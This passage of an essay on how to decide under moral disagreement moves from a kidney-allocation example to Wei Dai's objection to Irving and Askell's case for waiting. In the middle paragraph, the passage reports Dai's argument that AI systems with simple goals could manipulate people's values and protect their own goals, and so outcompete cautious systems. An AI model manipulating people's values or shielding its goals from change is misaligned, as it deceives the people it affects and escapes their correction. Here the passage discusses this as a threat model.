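The committee can't wait long, though, because a donated kidney survives for only a day or two outside the body. If nobody chooses, neither patient gets it. The hospital will therefore fall back on its existing rule, which isn't neutral either. Where that rule ignores registration, "no verdict" gives the critics what they want, while in Israel it would leave the supporters' rule in place. A tester who reports that a method gave no verdict should therefore say what will happen as a result and who prefers it.

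Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, commented online that he disagreed with Irving and Askell about inaction and should probably write a separate post about it. He gave no reasons in the comment, but some of his other writing suggests one. He has argued that AI systems with simple goals would have a large advantage over systems that serve people with complicated values and moral doubts, because they could more easily manipulate others' values and protect their own. If so, a cautious system that waited for people to finish discussing ethics could lose influence to less cautious ones. Its inaction would no longer leave the world as it would be without powerful AI, because other powerful systems would be acting.

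Wei Dai isn't opposed to delay in general. In later comments, he says the state of philosophy is a reason to warn loudly that civilisation is far from ready for a transition to advanced AI, but doesn't justify improvising from one's own philosophical views. These positions are consistent if the danger is that one system waits while others carry on. Irving and Askell's claim is most convincing where everyone can wait, or where nobody gains much by going first. A hospital choosing its long-term allocation rule is usually in that position. It can keep the old rule for another year while people argue, provided it counts the patients who would have done better under the new one.
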